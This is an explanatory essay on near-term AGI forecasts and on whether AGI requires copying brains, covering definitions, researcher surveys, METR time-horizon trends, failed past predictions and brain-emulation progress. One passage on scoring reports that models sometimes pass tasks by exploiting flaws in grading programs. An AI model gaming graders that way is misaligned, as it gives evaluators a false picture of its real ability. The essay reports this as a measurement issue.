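# The difficulty of replicating biological intelligence and predictions of near-term AGI

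## What exactly is in dispute?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that does most cognitive work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. Some forecasters, including leaders of the largest AI laboratories, expect it in one to four years, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) from the American research organisation RAND. Others argue that human and animal brains do things no machine is close to matching, and that the engineering will take decades or will fail. The dispute is partly about facts, but it also arises because people use the same word to mean different things and treat "possible", "feasible" and "soon" as the same claim.

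### Brains and neural networks

Biological intelligence is the ability of humans and other animals to perceive, act, learn and reason. It comes from nervous systems built out of nerve cells, or neurons. A neuron collects signals from other cells, and when enough of them arrive close together it fires, sending a short electrical pulse along a fibre to the cells downstream. The pulse affects the next neuron at a synapse, a junction where the first cell usually releases chemicals that make the second more or less likely to fire. Synapses strengthen and weaken with experience, and neuroscientists think much of learning and memory consists of those changes.

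An artificial neural network is a mathematical function modeled on the outline of this arrangement, without most of the detail. It consists of many small units. Each unit multiplies its inputs x₁ to xₙ by adjustable "weights" w₁ to wₙ, adds up the products and another adjustable number b, and applies a simple function f to the sum. Its output is f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b). A weight corresponds roughly to the strength of a synapse. Nothing in the formula corresponds to the chemistry of the cell or to the growth of new connections, and researchers disagree about whether such omissions matter.

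Training sets the weights, which begin as random numbers. The computer runs an example through the network, compares the output with the desired one, uses calculus to work out how a small change in each weight would alter the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. It repeats this over an enormous number of examples. In a large language model (LLM), the examples are text, and the network's task is to predict the next "token", a word or a fragment of one. Developers usually train an LLM further to follow instructions and solve problems. After that, the weights ordinarily stay fixed, whereas a brain keeps changing throughout life.

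Engineers measure training computation in FLOP (single arithmetic operations) and a machine's speed in FLOP/s (operations per second). By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP per weight per token, so a network with 100 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens of text needs around 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Many forecasts of near-term AGI rely on "scaling", which means improving a model by giving it more weights, data and computation while keeping the basic method.

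### How the date depends on the definition

Fletcher and Khan (2026) point out in *Pathways to AGI* that there is no agreed definition of AGI. The companies that build the leading models each promote their own. OpenAI's charter describes systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", Google DeepMind describes systems "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks", and Microsoft refers to matching human performance at all tasks. Matching humans at all tasks is a much higher bar than matching them at most, and economically valuable work is a very different category from cognitive tasks. None of these definitions specifies whether AI should be compared with the best person at each task, an average person, or someone picked at random.

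RAND's definition, from Sarma and colleagues, is close to OpenAI's and covers systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. Academic definitions often use other criteria. The AI researcher François Chollet, whose account Fletcher and Khan summarise, defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, because developers can achieve high performance on known tasks with enough data. A system could meet the definition in OpenAI's charter and still do badly by Chollet's measure if its developers had prepared it at great expense for each kind of work.

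The clearest evidence that the wording of the question changes the predicted date comes from surveys of AI researchers. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked some respondents in 2023 about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked others about "full automation of labor", which arrives when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. They told both groups to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

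The combined forecast gave HLMI an even chance by 2047 and full automation an even chance only by 2116, 69 years later. The gap is surprising because the two sound like nearly the same event. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. AI Impacts, the research project that runs the survey, repeated it in December 2024 and published the results as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The gap persisted. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the results, gives the new dates as 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for full automation.

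Grace and colleagues do not know the cause, but they offer several guesses. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. The respondents who forecast full automation had first given dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named an occupation likely to be among the last automated. Thinking through particular jobs may have made them more cautious. They may also have pictured physical handling when they thought of occupations and desk work when they thought of tasks. Or they may have read the question as one about adoption, despite being instructed otherwise. Sarma and colleagues, who had language models draft most of their text and then checked it, also treat full automation this way, describing it as a target that requires economic deployment.

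Even the label HLMI has had more than one definition. Sarma and colleagues also list an older one, machines that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", which is a much lower bar than beating human workers at every task. A headline date for "human-level AI" therefore means little unless one knows which wording the respondents saw. In a reanalysis of the 2023 answers, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends a summary that covers both questions: a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations is feasible by 2048, and an 80% chance by 2103. This summary represents the researchers' answers more fairly than a single year would, though it is harder to quote.

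### Capability, deployment and social change

Two forecasters can also share a definition but predict dates for different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages. Capability comes first, when a system with the ability exists somewhere, probably inside the company that made it. Deployment follows when people build the ability into widely used products and workflows. Social transformation begins when the effects on productivity, jobs, security or international politics become large enough to measure. Computer scientists usually forecast capability and economists usually forecast transformation, so a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right.

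How long the stages take is uncertain. When American factories electrified, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. But signing up for a chatbot is a much smaller step than reorganising a factory, so ChatGPT's rapid uptake does not show that the old delays have gone.

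The stages do not explain the whole disagreement. In *The AI expectations gap*, a research note from the AI company Anthropic, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) compared the company's own staff with American adults. They found that 91% of the staff and 39% of the public expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff, compared with 5% of American workers, expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then. In both groups, people who expected AI to take over more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The two groups therefore differ mainly over what AI will be able to do, and much less over how that would affect jobs. Anthropic's employees are not neutral judges of their own product, and the comparison does not cover the dispute between computer scientists and economists, but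 it shows that people disagree about capability even when deployment is set aside. Sarma and colleagues reach a similar view of the experts, who often disagree widely despite having similar training, working in the same organisations and looking at the same data.

### Four goals

People who talk about replicating human intelligence may have any of four projects in mind.

The most literal way to replicate biological intelligence is to copy a particular brain. Whole brain emulation would run a detailed model of one person's or animal's brain on a computer so that it behaves as the original does. This needs a connectome, a map of the neurons and their connections, and a good deal of knowledge about what each cell and synapse does.

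A looser project is to find out which principles make brains work and build machines on them, without reproducing any individual brain. Artificial neural networks began partly with this aim, as did much early AI research, when the field overlapped with psychology. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) quote Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, who said the field aimed both to get computers to do smart things so that people need not do them and to simulate human beings to learn how they work. A program can serve one of these aims and be useless for the other. For example, a chess engine that examines millions of positions plays superbly, but studying it reveals very little about how a grandmaster thinks.

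Most definitions of AGI describe a system that matches the brain's performance across a wide enough range of tasks, however it works internally. Achieving that range is the hard part. Nobody calls search engines AGI, even though, as Fletcher and Khan observe, they have long recalled more facts than any person can.

Matching economic output is another separate standard, because it depends on prices, customers and rivals as well as on ability. Fletcher and Khan describe a proposal by Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, to count "transformative AI" as achieved once AI agents could get hired, without revealing what they are, for half of all jobs weighted by pay. They also describe leaked documents in which Microsoft and OpenAI tied the declaration of AGI to $100 billion in profits. A limited product might earn that much by selling very widely, and a far more capable system might never do so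 if competitors gave away something similar.

Applying evidence about one of these projects to another requires an argument. Slow progress in mapping brains is bad news for emulation, but it is not obvious what it implies for software that does office work. Likewise, strong sales do not show that a machine has a person's general competence.

### Possible, feasible and near

There are also three different claims about machine minds. The first is that they are possible in principle, meaning that something other than a brain could have general intelligence. The second is that they are feasible in practice, meaning that people could build one with the time, data, computation and money they might realistically have. The third is that they are near, meaning that people will build one by some date, for instance within ten years. Each claim implies the ones before it, but someone can accept an earlier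 claim and reject a later one.

Van Rooij and colleagues accept only that AGI is possible in principle. They grant, for the sake of argument, that human cognition is a form of computation, so that some algorithm behaves as people do. They then claim to prove that finding such an algorithm by machine learning is intractable, meaning that the resources required grow too fast with the size of the problem to be available in practice. They take their motto from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who remarked that flying pigs are possible in principle too, and that "possible in principle bakes no bread". They criticise the AI industry for concluding that AGI is inevitable and close because cognition could be computation. That inference is invalid whether or not their proof succeeds.

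A person can also consistently think that AGI is feasible but far away, or that it is feasible but depends on ideas nobody has had yet. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews polled 103 researchers who had written or contributed to papers on AI. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the poll, only 3.9% thought AGI could not be achieved, but 52.4% thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough. Yet 66% said that AGI already exists or will arrive within five years, so at least 19 of the 103 must have given both answers. The sample is too small to represent the field, but it shows that thinking current methods will not produce AGI is separate from thinking AGI is far away.

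### What the difficulty of copying biology can show

People who argue from biology that AGI is not near usually identify something brains have and claim that engineers cannot reproduce it soon. This counts against a near-term forecast only to the extent that the predicted AGI would need the same thing, a premise that they often leave unstated.

How much a missing biological feature counts against a forecast depends on what the forecast predicts. If machines lack the exact wiring of a human brain, a forecast of whole brain emulation fails, but a forecast of software that does most cognitive work stands unless somebody shows that such work depends on the wiring. If machines can't pick up a new skill from a handful of examples, they are not AGI on Chollet's definition, which more or less equates intelligence with that ability. On OpenAI's definition, the lack matters only if it keeps machines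 out of a large share of valuable work. The lack of a dexterous body counts against a forecast of HLMI, because "every task" includes surgery and wiring a house, but not against a forecast limited to cognitive work.

Forecasters who say that AGI can do without an ability that people use at work all the time should likewise be able to say what will replace it, such as more data, more computation or some other method.

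### The main camps

Some people think AGI has already arrived. In the Cybernews poll, 22.3% of the researchers said so, and Fletcher and Khan cite Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, as speculating that some current models have reached a kind of AGI.

A second group, which includes several heads of AI laboratories, expects AGI within a few years from continued scaling and better algorithms, and some of its members expect AI systems to speed up AI research itself. (Outside forecasters are cooler about a sudden acceleration: in a pilot study in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), AI forecasting experts gave a median 20% chance, and skilled generalist forecasters 8%, that six years of progress would soon be squeezed into two.)

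Other researchers think that AGI is achievable but that current methods lack something essential, such as the ability to keep learning after training. They disagree widely about how long it will take to find the missing ideas.

Some economists and computer scientists are less interested in when the capability appears, because they expect institutions to absorb it over decades.

Van Rooij and colleagues speak for those who regard human-like AI as possible on paper and out of reach in practice.

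A few philosophers go further and deny that computation could ever amount to a mind. If they are right, a machine could not think, but it might still be able to do the work that people do.

Some critics distrust the concept of AGI itself. Fletcher and Khan, for example, would treat it as a contested area of research rather than a milestone that a winning company can declare.

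## What do near-term predictions rest on, and how have earlier ones fared?

People who expect AGI within a few years rely mostly on trends in what AI systems can do, especially the length of the software tasks they can finish. Many of their predicted dates moved much closer in November 2026, when METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, published evidence that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Large surveys of researchers still give later dates.

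### The forecasts at the end of 2026

The companies seldom attach probabilities to dates. Anthropic wrote in its March 2025 recommendations to the White House that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning AI with intellectual abilities at or above those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. OpenAI aims to build an AI system that can do AI research by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a conference in December 2026 that progress would speed up again in 2027. He also predicted that people's expectations of AI will have "totally changed" by the end of that year, according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026), but this is too vague to check.

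The most detailed forecasts of near-term AGI come from the AI Futures Project, a small group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. The group forecasts several milestones separately. The "automated coder" milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A "superhuman AI researcher" can take over AI research as a whole. A "top-expert-dominating AI" is at least as good as the best human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks, a higher bar than most definitions of AGI.

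In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that the automated coder would exist by mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland gave a 50% chance by mid-2030. By November all the group's forecasters thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, and they gave a 35% to 65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes these figures in *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026) and puts his own chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. The group's forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development, so a pause by governments or companies would not prove them wrong.

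In July 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus, a website that combines its members' predictions, was August 2028 for "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for a stricter standard that includes a robotics task. Sarma and colleagues note that estimates on questions of this kind have shrunk from about 50 years away to about five.

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gives much later dates. The institute defines AGI as a system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI will exist before 2100 and, if it does, a median date of 2050. Together, these answers imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The latest AI Impacts date for HLMI, 2042, falls in between.

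The sharp revisions in November depended largely on one investigation. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and found that its models' scores on an internal capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research. Lifland moved his median forecast for the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027. Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI could improve itself, wrote in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that AI was already much better at AI research than he had realised.

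Outsiders cannot check the basis for these revisions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Some reactions went further than a revised date. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, warned of a "reasonable chance" of a mass-casualty disaster or the overthrow of the government within six months. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes his view as an outlier even among people who worry about extreme risks, most of whom think such dangers are more likely to be a few years away.

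### How METR measures a time horizon

Before the Anthropic investigation, the main evidence for short timelines was METR's chart of time horizons. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's 2025 paper introducing the measure, includes the task of speeding up a Python program by moving its work to a graphics processor, which takes a human specialist about eight hours.

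METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert. It then has an AI system attempt the tasks and, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out, fits a logistic curve to the results. If t is the human time, the curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·log₂ t))

where a and b are numbers chosen to match the system's record. When a equals b·log₂ t, the probability is exactly one half, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(a/b). Each doubling of the human time lowers the odds of success by the same factor, and b sets how steeply they fall. An 80% horizon is always shorter than a 50% one. With b at 0.7, for example, a system with a 50% horizon of four hours would have an 80% horizon of about one hour.

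A five-hour horizon means that the system succeeds at about half of the test tasks that take people five hours, though it may finish them in minutes. These tasks are mostly software engineering and related technical work, so the system cannot necessarily do half of everything people do in five hours.

METR's first chart showed the longest time horizon doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. After METR added longer tasks and removed some flawed ones in January 2026, the trend since 2024 was much steeper. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts growth at roughly tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. The AI Futures Project's forecasters used doubling times of 4 and 4.5 months in their April update.

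### From a trend to a date

To turn the trend into a forecast, one needs a starting horizon, a doubling time and a judgement about how long a horizon the milestone requires. In April 2026 Kokotajlo judged that an automated coder would need an 80% horizon of one year, or about 2,000 working hours. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, had an 80% horizon of about four hours, so the horizon would have to grow about 500-fold, which takes about nine doublings.

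If the horizon doubles every four months, nine doublings take three years and the milestone arrives in spring 2029. If the old seven-month pace returns, they take a little over five years and it arrives in summer 2031. Changing the required horizon matters less. Returning to Kokotajlo's earlier requirement of three years would add six months at the faster pace or eleven at the slower one.

Even the faster calculation gives a later date than mid-2028, Kokotajlo's median at the time. One reason is that in the AI Futures Project's model, AI can speed up the research that produces better AI, so later doublings can take less time than earlier ones. How strongly the curve should bend is a matter of judgement, and the AI Futures Project named this in its August 2026 update as one of two "huge weaknesses" of the method. The other is that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder,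 or whether any finite one does.

The August update therefore added two other ways to estimate a date. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company, and the other, which the group prefers, extrapolates how much AI speeds up coding. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making coding inside AI companies twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up. On these estimates, the gain must grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date in spring 2028.

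His starting figure of 2 is a compromise between very different estimates. Anthropic's employees reported an average fourfold speed-up in an internal survey, while METR found a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2 times in a study but considered that result too low. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 delays the milestone by only about a year, because the calculation depends much more on how quickly the gain doubles than on its present size. But the evidence for the doubling time is even weaker and comes largely from the same employee surveys.

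All three methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. But they chose the inputs for every method themselves, and they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously chosen numbers that fit their existing views. The agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had chosen the inputs.

### Where the extrapolation is weak

METR has little data on long tasks, which matter most for the forecast. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval was 2.3 times the central estimate.

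These gaps affect the horizons more than they affect the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler, recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and they rose by 28% to 47% when the analysis accounted for people's failed attempts. The reanalysis could not rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, their times would make those tasks look too short, and the true doubling time could be different.

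A steady doubling time also suggests that each doubling is about as hard as the one before, which may be false. The statistician William Fithian compared human completion times with AI results on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). Among tasks that took people between about 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any more difficult for AI. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes the speed of models' progress through the easier range a poor guide to their future progress.

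A system that succeeds 50% of the time can be very useful where someone can easily check its work, as programmers often can by running tests, but it cannot replace an employee whose mistakes are serious or hard to notice. Forecasters can use the 80% horizon instead, though even that success rate is well below the reliability that many jobs require.

Cheating also complicates the scoring. Models sometimes pass a task by exploiting a flaw in the grading program instead of doing the work. METR counts a run as a failure when it detects this, which may understate the ability of a model that could have solved the task honestly. Cheating that METR misses may overstate a model's ability. The more often models cheat, the more the measured horizon depends on how METR detects and scores cheating.

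METR's original tasks are also unusually tidy, in that a computer can check the answer to most of them, as in coding and mathematics. Models tend to improve most on such tasks, because developers train them partly through reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and the training strengthens whatever earns a reward. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) extended METR's tests to longer and more open-ended work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the exponential trend continued on some capabilities but that models were weaker where a task called for judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

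Company records of AI use give a better idea of how well the chart applies to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer and technologist Ramez Naam calculates from company data that AI completes 80% of real research tasks only when they take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI or nine minutes at Google. Horizons estimated from benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap comes from how METR times its tasks. It uses skilled people who are new to the code, and an expert who knows the code can be up to ten times faster. Adjusting for a tenfold difference still leaves the benchmark estimates three or four times as long.

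A constant 33-fold gap would only delay the forecast by about five doublings, or 20 months at the faster pace. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts.

OpenAI's figures partly support him. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents completed 23% of tasks lasting two to four hours in March and 46% in October. For tasks lasting four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The October rate for the longer tasks was higher than the March rate for tasks half as long. If the mix of tasks stayed similar, the length at which agents succeed about a quarter of the time more than doubled in seven months, which is at least as fast as METR's older trend.

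Agents may therefore be improving quickly on difficult tasks while still failing at some short ones. Their success seems to depend heavily on the type of work. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. A single number for task length doesn't show that difference, and a company that wanted to replace its engineers would need agents that could do both.

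The recent pace may not last either. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizeable share of spending on computation. Companies could increase spending on reinforcement learning very quickly while it was small, but after that it can grow only about as fast as their total budgets.

### What surveys of researchers add

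In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main American scientific society, published its *Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*. The panel surveyed 475 people, about two-thirds of them academics, and 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. People who doubt that AGI is near often cite this figure.

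The survey is weaker evidence about dates than it appears, because its question was about a method, not a date. Respondents also had to decide for themselves what counted as a current approach. Someone who thought of larger chatbots could answer "unlikely" and still expect AGI soon from models that use reinforcement learning and tools, which were new at the time. The sample was not random, and most of the progress that changed forecasters' views in 2026 came after the survey. The survey does show that a large group of informed people doubted the main assumption behind many forecasts of near-term AGI.

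The AI Impacts surveys include questions about dates, but the answers depend on how the question is framed. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers for the year in which high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would reach a given probability and others for its probability by a given year. The second version tends to produce later dates, although a person with settled beliefs should give consistent answers to both. Sarma and colleagues estimate that framing shifts the predicted dates by 10 to 15 years when the definition of HLMI is held fixed.

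Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier, and the median for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier. ChatGPT launched between the two surveys, so a change of view is understandable, but a shift of 48 years suggests that many respondents had no firm opinion about the date. The surveys are good evidence that researchers are uncertain and that their expectations have moved earlier, but much weaker evidence for any particular decade.

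### Predictions that came too early

AI researchers have been predicting human-level machines since the field began. In 1965 Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Two years later Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), predicted that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation". Simon and his colleague Allen Newell had also predicted in the late 1950s that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty.

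Early AI researchers had seen real progress as programs proved theorems in logic and solved puzzles, and they assumed that the same methods would extend to larger problems. But many of the programs worked by searching through possibilities, and the number of these grows extremely fast with the size of the problem. Faster computers were not enough to overcome that. Everyday knowledge, which the puzzles hardly needed, also proved very difficult to write down.

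In *How We're Predicting AI, or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. More than a third put its arrival 15 to 25 years after the prediction, regardless of the decade, and experts' dates were much like those of non-experts. A prediction about 20 years ahead is near enough to attract attention, but few people will hold its author to account after that long. The collection is also biased, because someone who expects AI in 20 years is more likely to publish a date than someone who expects it in 200 or has no idea.

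Some recent predictions have also failed. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, advised hospitals to stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, perhaps ten. Hospitals still employ radiologists and train new ones. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. He later said this had come true at Anthropic and some of the companies it works with, but it was not true of software in general.

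To test such optimism, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, formerly of MIT, published a list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel on 1 January 2018. He has graded them every January since. Many take the form "no earlier than" a given year. For example, he does not expect a robot that seems as intelligent and attentive as a dog before 2048. His general warning that driverless cars would spread much more slowly than their makers claimed has held up well.

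One of Brooks's forecasts fared less well. He wrote that a driverless taxi service that let riders choose where to be picked up and dropped off, even in only part of a large American city, would come no earlier than 2032. Waymo opened such a service to everyone in San Francisco in 2024. Brooks emphasises that remote staff help the cars when they get stuck, so his verdict depends on what "driverless" means.

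### Predictions that came too late

Sceptics and cautious experts have often been wrong too. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus ridiculed the chess programs of the day in a paper for RAND, and in 1967 a program called Mac Hack beat him. He protested that he had been describing existing programs and had made no prediction. In 1997, after the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat people at Go. The program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, 19 years later.

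Forecasters have often underestimated AI progress since language models took off. In 2021 the statistician Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of AI progress, and the forecasters expected the best score on a set of competition mathematics problems to reach about 13% by the middle of 2022, but it reached 50%. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts gave about a 9% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on other questions, gave about 2%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. The institute has since concluded from newer benchmark results that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

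People who already expected rapid progress have also underestimated it. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recounts a forecast from early 2026 that the longest 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by year's end. About a month later, Claude Opus 4.6 reached roughly 12 hours. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expected AI to speed up AI progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimated a factor close to 2 for Anthropic. Even Kokotajlo had given an acceleration like the one that occurred only about a 4% chance.

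The sceptics mostly underestimated how soon machines would pass a particular test, while optimists such as Simon and Minsky mostly overestimated how much general ability would come with such successes. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made both errors in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). He guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, but Deep Blue could only play chess.

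A forecast of AGI from time horizons makes both kinds of prediction. It assumes that scores on a set of software tasks will keep rising, which recent history supports. It also assumes that a system with a long enough horizon on those tasks can do the rest of an engineer's job, or most cognitive work. Simon and Minsky made a similar assumption and were wrong, although today's models can do far more kinds of work than the programs of the 1960s.

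### How much the record can tell

The failure of past predictions cannot show that AGI is still far away. Predictions that it would arrive by 2020 were wrong whether AGI arrives in 2028 or 2128, so the record of failed predictions would look much the same in 2026 either way.

The decades without success are weak evidence about how soon AGI will arrive. Researchers have been trying since 1956, the usual date for the founding of the field. If we knew only that they had failed for 70 years, we could estimate their chance of success with a simple rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. After n years of failure, the chance of success in the next k years is k/(n + k + 1). For the next five years that is 5/76, or just under 7%. The rule treats every year as equally promising, which is wrong because computation and investment have grown so much, so the figure is better as a starting point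 than as a forecast. Raising it to 50% or more requires evidence about current systems.

The record of past forecasts helps in judging how much confidence a forecaster deserves. Experts have missed by large margins in both directions, so a narrow range of dates needs unusually good evidence. One partly redacted report moved Lifland's median date for a superhuman AI researcher by three years, which suggests that the evidence does not yet narrow the date much. Predicting benchmark scores well a year ahead does not show that a forecaster can predict when AGI will arrive. Sarma and colleagues point out that the field has hardly any resolved forecasts for checking whether events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time.

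The newest short forecasts mostly avoid the comfortably distant dates that Armstrong and Sotala found in earlier predictions. If 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher or a deliberate slowdown that explains its absence, the AI Futures Project will have been wrong about something it considered likely. Its estimate of 35% to 65% for top-expert-dominating AI is harder to prove wrong, because an event with a probability near one half often fails to happen. Christiano's warning of a "reasonable chance" is even harder to test. Intermediate results, such as whether OpenAI's agents keep improving on research tasks of four to eight hours and whether METR's staff begin to find AI-designed tests useful, will be more informative than these deadlines.

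## How hard is it to copy a brain, and would AGI require it?

Forecasts of near-term AGI do not assume that anyone understands the brain, and efforts to copy brains have gone much more slowly than progress in AI. Neuroscientists published the wiring of a roundworm with 300 neurons in 1986, but forty years later nobody can run a faithful copy of its nervous system on a computer. A human brain has 86 billion neurons. Whether the slow progress on the worm suggests that matching human intelligence is far off depends on what makes copying hard and on whether AGI requires it.

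### What counts as a copy

A program can behave like a brain without working like one. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, call a model a simulation if it only has to match the brain's outputs, and an emulation if it produces them through the same internal causes, at whatever level of detail the modeller has chosen. In their example, a language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer's style very well, but if a friend asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably invent one. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

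Zanichelli and colleagues require fairly little of a minimal emulation. It must include nearly all the neurons, connect them according to an accurate map of the synapses, distinguish between cell types, and run on the timescale of individual spikes. Each neuron can be a simple "point" with no internal structure. Learning is not required, so a model could qualify without being able to form memories. In *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), the project's leader, Schons, says he thinks a viable emulation also needs hormones and similar chemical signals, as well as wiring that changes with experience. No existing model meets all his requirements.

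To emulate a brain, researchers map its neurons and their connections, record the neurons' activity in a living animal, work out how each neuron and synapse behaves, run the resulting model, and compare it with the animal. Mapping destroys the brain, so to get both kinds of data from one animal, researchers have to record the activity before mapping. The table, based mostly on Zanichelli and colleagues, shows how far researchers have got with five species.

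| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Largest recordings of single neurons | Most ambitious models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 300 | Complete, for about ten worms | About half the neurons, for minutes | 136 neurons steering a simulated body |
| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, proofreading unfinished | Over 70,000 neurons, once a second for two hours | Single circuits, such as eye control |
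| Fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain | Complete | Parts of the brain | Almost every neuron in the brain, in simplified form |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, mostly not proofread | About a million neurons, twice a second | The whole cortex, at rest |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, with 104 neurons proofread | About 100 neurons, for 10 to 20 minutes | 86 billion simplified neurons with estimated wiring |

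### Mapping the wiring

To map a brain, researchers preserve it chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice. It sometimes splits one neuron into pieces or joins two together, and people have to find and correct these mistakes by hand. This proofreading costs far more than the imaging.

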